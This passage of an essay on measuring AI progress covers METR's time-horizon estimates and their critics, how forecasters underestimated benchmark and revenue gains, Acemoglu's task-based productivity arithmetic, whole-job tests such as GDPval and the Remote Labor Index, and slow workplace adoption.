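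METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a flatter curve, and so a lower 80% horizon, without getting worse at anything (METR, 2026).

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models. Cotra reports time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks hard enough for a model to fail in order to find the model's limit, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the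 measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length grows tenfold in a year. By Cotra's account, it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which is less than fourfold growth per year.

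### Criticisms of the tasks and the scale

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, and that these were of kinds that AI companies train on. A company that concentrated on a dozen similar tasks could therefore lengthen its model's horizon without making it better at much else. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, up from 170, but METR (2026) acknowledged that it still had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do.

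Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for those 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI too, but that between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time adds almost nothing to the difficulty. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay regular for tasks longer than those METR had.

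They also found that repeated runs of a task add less information than independent runs would. All of an AI's attempts at the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate, because too few people had finished the task or nobody had a valid time.

The uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both under various assumptions. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. If all the human times are half what they should be, every model's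 horizon is also half what it should be, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, though, which could distort the growth as well. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

So for tasks like METR's, the speed of growth is fairly well established, but the exact number of hours is much less certain. It is unclear how far either applies to other work. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance "drops substantially" when a person judges the whole result, instead of a program checking part of it. The time a task takes a human may not be the right scale for such work. Nguyen and Fithian cite research on a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

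METR's November update included some work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

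*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap between estimates based on METR's chart and what OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing a seven-hour horizon by 33 leaves about 13 minutes. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, since the estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. But OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so the direction of the gap isn't in doubt.

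### How forecasters did

People who forecast AI progress have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd found that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

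| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
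| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a collection of hundreds of original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In August 2025, Todd forecast how well models would score on it, and he was more optimistic than most of his panel. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40%, already above his forecast for the end of 2026. He expected 97% in 2030, and models nearly reached that score more than three years early.

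He did better on METR's 80% horizon, for which he predicted six hours by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of that year with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but their forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

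Timing helps to explain the good FrontierMath forecast. In late 2024 the best score was 2%, until OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates forecasts made before that result from those made after it. By the end of 2024, the best score was already higher than the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The later group had seen the same problems and deadline, and changed their forecasts because of one new score.

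### Whether thinking in lists caused the errors

Lists of tasks can't explain an error in forecasting a FrontierMath score, because that score is itself a result on a list of tasks, and the list measured the rise well until it was nearly saturated. Someone who looks at tasks one by one may still miss what happens when a system gets better at everything together.

Todd himself attributes his errors to how he projected trends. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He also thought of progress in percentage points. If scores keep doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% will be followed by a gain of four points and then a gain of eight. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

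Cotra's error looks similar, in that she knew what the measure covered but misjudged how fast it would rise. In January 2026, she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. November's figure of about a working week lies between her two guesses, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which is further evidence against blaming lists, because revenue is about as broad as a measure can be and includes whatever customers find worth paying for. Older forecasts weren't consistently too low, either. An Open Philanthropy analysis of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

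The forecasts about open mathematical problems are the best evidence for the other side. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. He assumed that progress on the listed problems would not carry over to original mathematics. It did carry over there, where a computer can check a proof, but it has carried over much less to designing evaluations, so the opposite assumption would have been wrong for that work.

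On this evidence, narrow framing accompanied most of the errors and probably contributed to a few of them. A proper test would compare the errors of two groups of forecasters, one given only scores on separate tasks and the other given results from whole jobs.

### Adding up tasks to forecast the economy

Economists also use lists of tasks, and their forecasts depend on them much more heavily. The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, who later that year shared the Nobel prize in economics, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and estimates how much AI will save on each. If the savings are small, the gain in total productivity is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects times the average saving there. His main estimate for ten years goes like this:

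1. AI could affect about 19.9% of the tasks people do in the United States, weighted by wages.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. 19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

So AI would raise productivity by about two-thirds of 1% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.53%, reasoning that the early experiments had used easy-to-learn tasks and that later tasks would be harder.

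The multiplication is sound, but the list of tasks and the estimated savings predate most of the progress that Todd describes. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study in which people and GPT-4 judged which existing tasks a language model could speed up, and the 27% comes from experiments with models of about the same age. Suppose that newer models affect 40% of tasks, that half of those are worth handing over, and that AI saves 50% of the labour cost. The same formula then gives 40% × 50% × 50% × 0.53 ≈ 5.3%, eight times the original estimate. Nobody has shown that these larger figures are right, but the inputs could easily change this much in a decade.

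The list also has no entry for work that doesn't exist yet. If AI helped to find a drug for a disease that nobody can treat today, the gain would not be a saving on any current task. Acemoglu discusses new tasks, and argues that some would do harm, such as designing programs that manipulate people online. A defender could add that each of Acemoglu's figures can be checked and replaced, whereas a forecaster who allows for unlimited new tasks can arrive at any figure. That is an advantage, provided somebody does replace them.

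The effect of automating a task also depends on how much of the rest of the job is automated. Suppose a job consists of ten hours of separate work and AI takes over one hour at a time. A sum over tasks counts each hour equally, but a person can do twice as many jobs as before once AI does five of the hours, and ten times as many once it does nine. After the tenth, the job needs no person. A formula for small savings misses most of that acceleration. However, a company can't run the job without a person while even one hard-to-automate hour remains.

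### Tests of whole jobs

Some testers have therefore tried using complete pieces of work. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

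The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers were paid to do, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept the finished project. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still described AI as failing on more than 95% of such projects.

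In the same spring, models scored 83% on GDPval and below 5% on the freelance projects, though both tests are meant to sample paid work. Part of the difference is subject matter, because GDPval consists largely of documents and the freelance projects contain a lot of sound, video and design. Another part is probably that the freelance projects require many pieces of work to be combined. A GDPval task includes everything the model needs and requires only one result, which a grader may still prefer despite a small flaw. A client can reject a whole freelance project because of one corrupted file.

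Scores have been rising quickly, so neither figure describes the best current models. Two more recent results are Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench in September and Hong's finding in November that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

A test can also measure people working with a model. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others had in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. A task like this is slow to saturate because the program can nearly always be made a little faster. It also gives a figure that a manager can use, although only for one kind of work.

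### Use at work

Companies have changed more slowly than the scores. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as the year before.

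The productivity figures don't show a jump. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years.

A jump in productivity growth would be surprising at this level of use, however capable the models are. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks, the share in Todd's review, and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves about 1.4% of working time in total. That is about half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release, and productivity growth varies by more than that for other reasons. Acemoglu's formula would have given a figure of about this size from the same two numbers.

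Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that capability has grown slowly. A pharmacy may leave a good model unused because its insurer objects, its stock system is 20 years old, or nobody has had time to test the model. Low use is better evidence against forecasts of job losses or fast economic growth drawn directly from test scores. A model's score on a mathematics test can rise from 40% to 94% within a year while the pharmacy keeps using the help desk it bought the year before.
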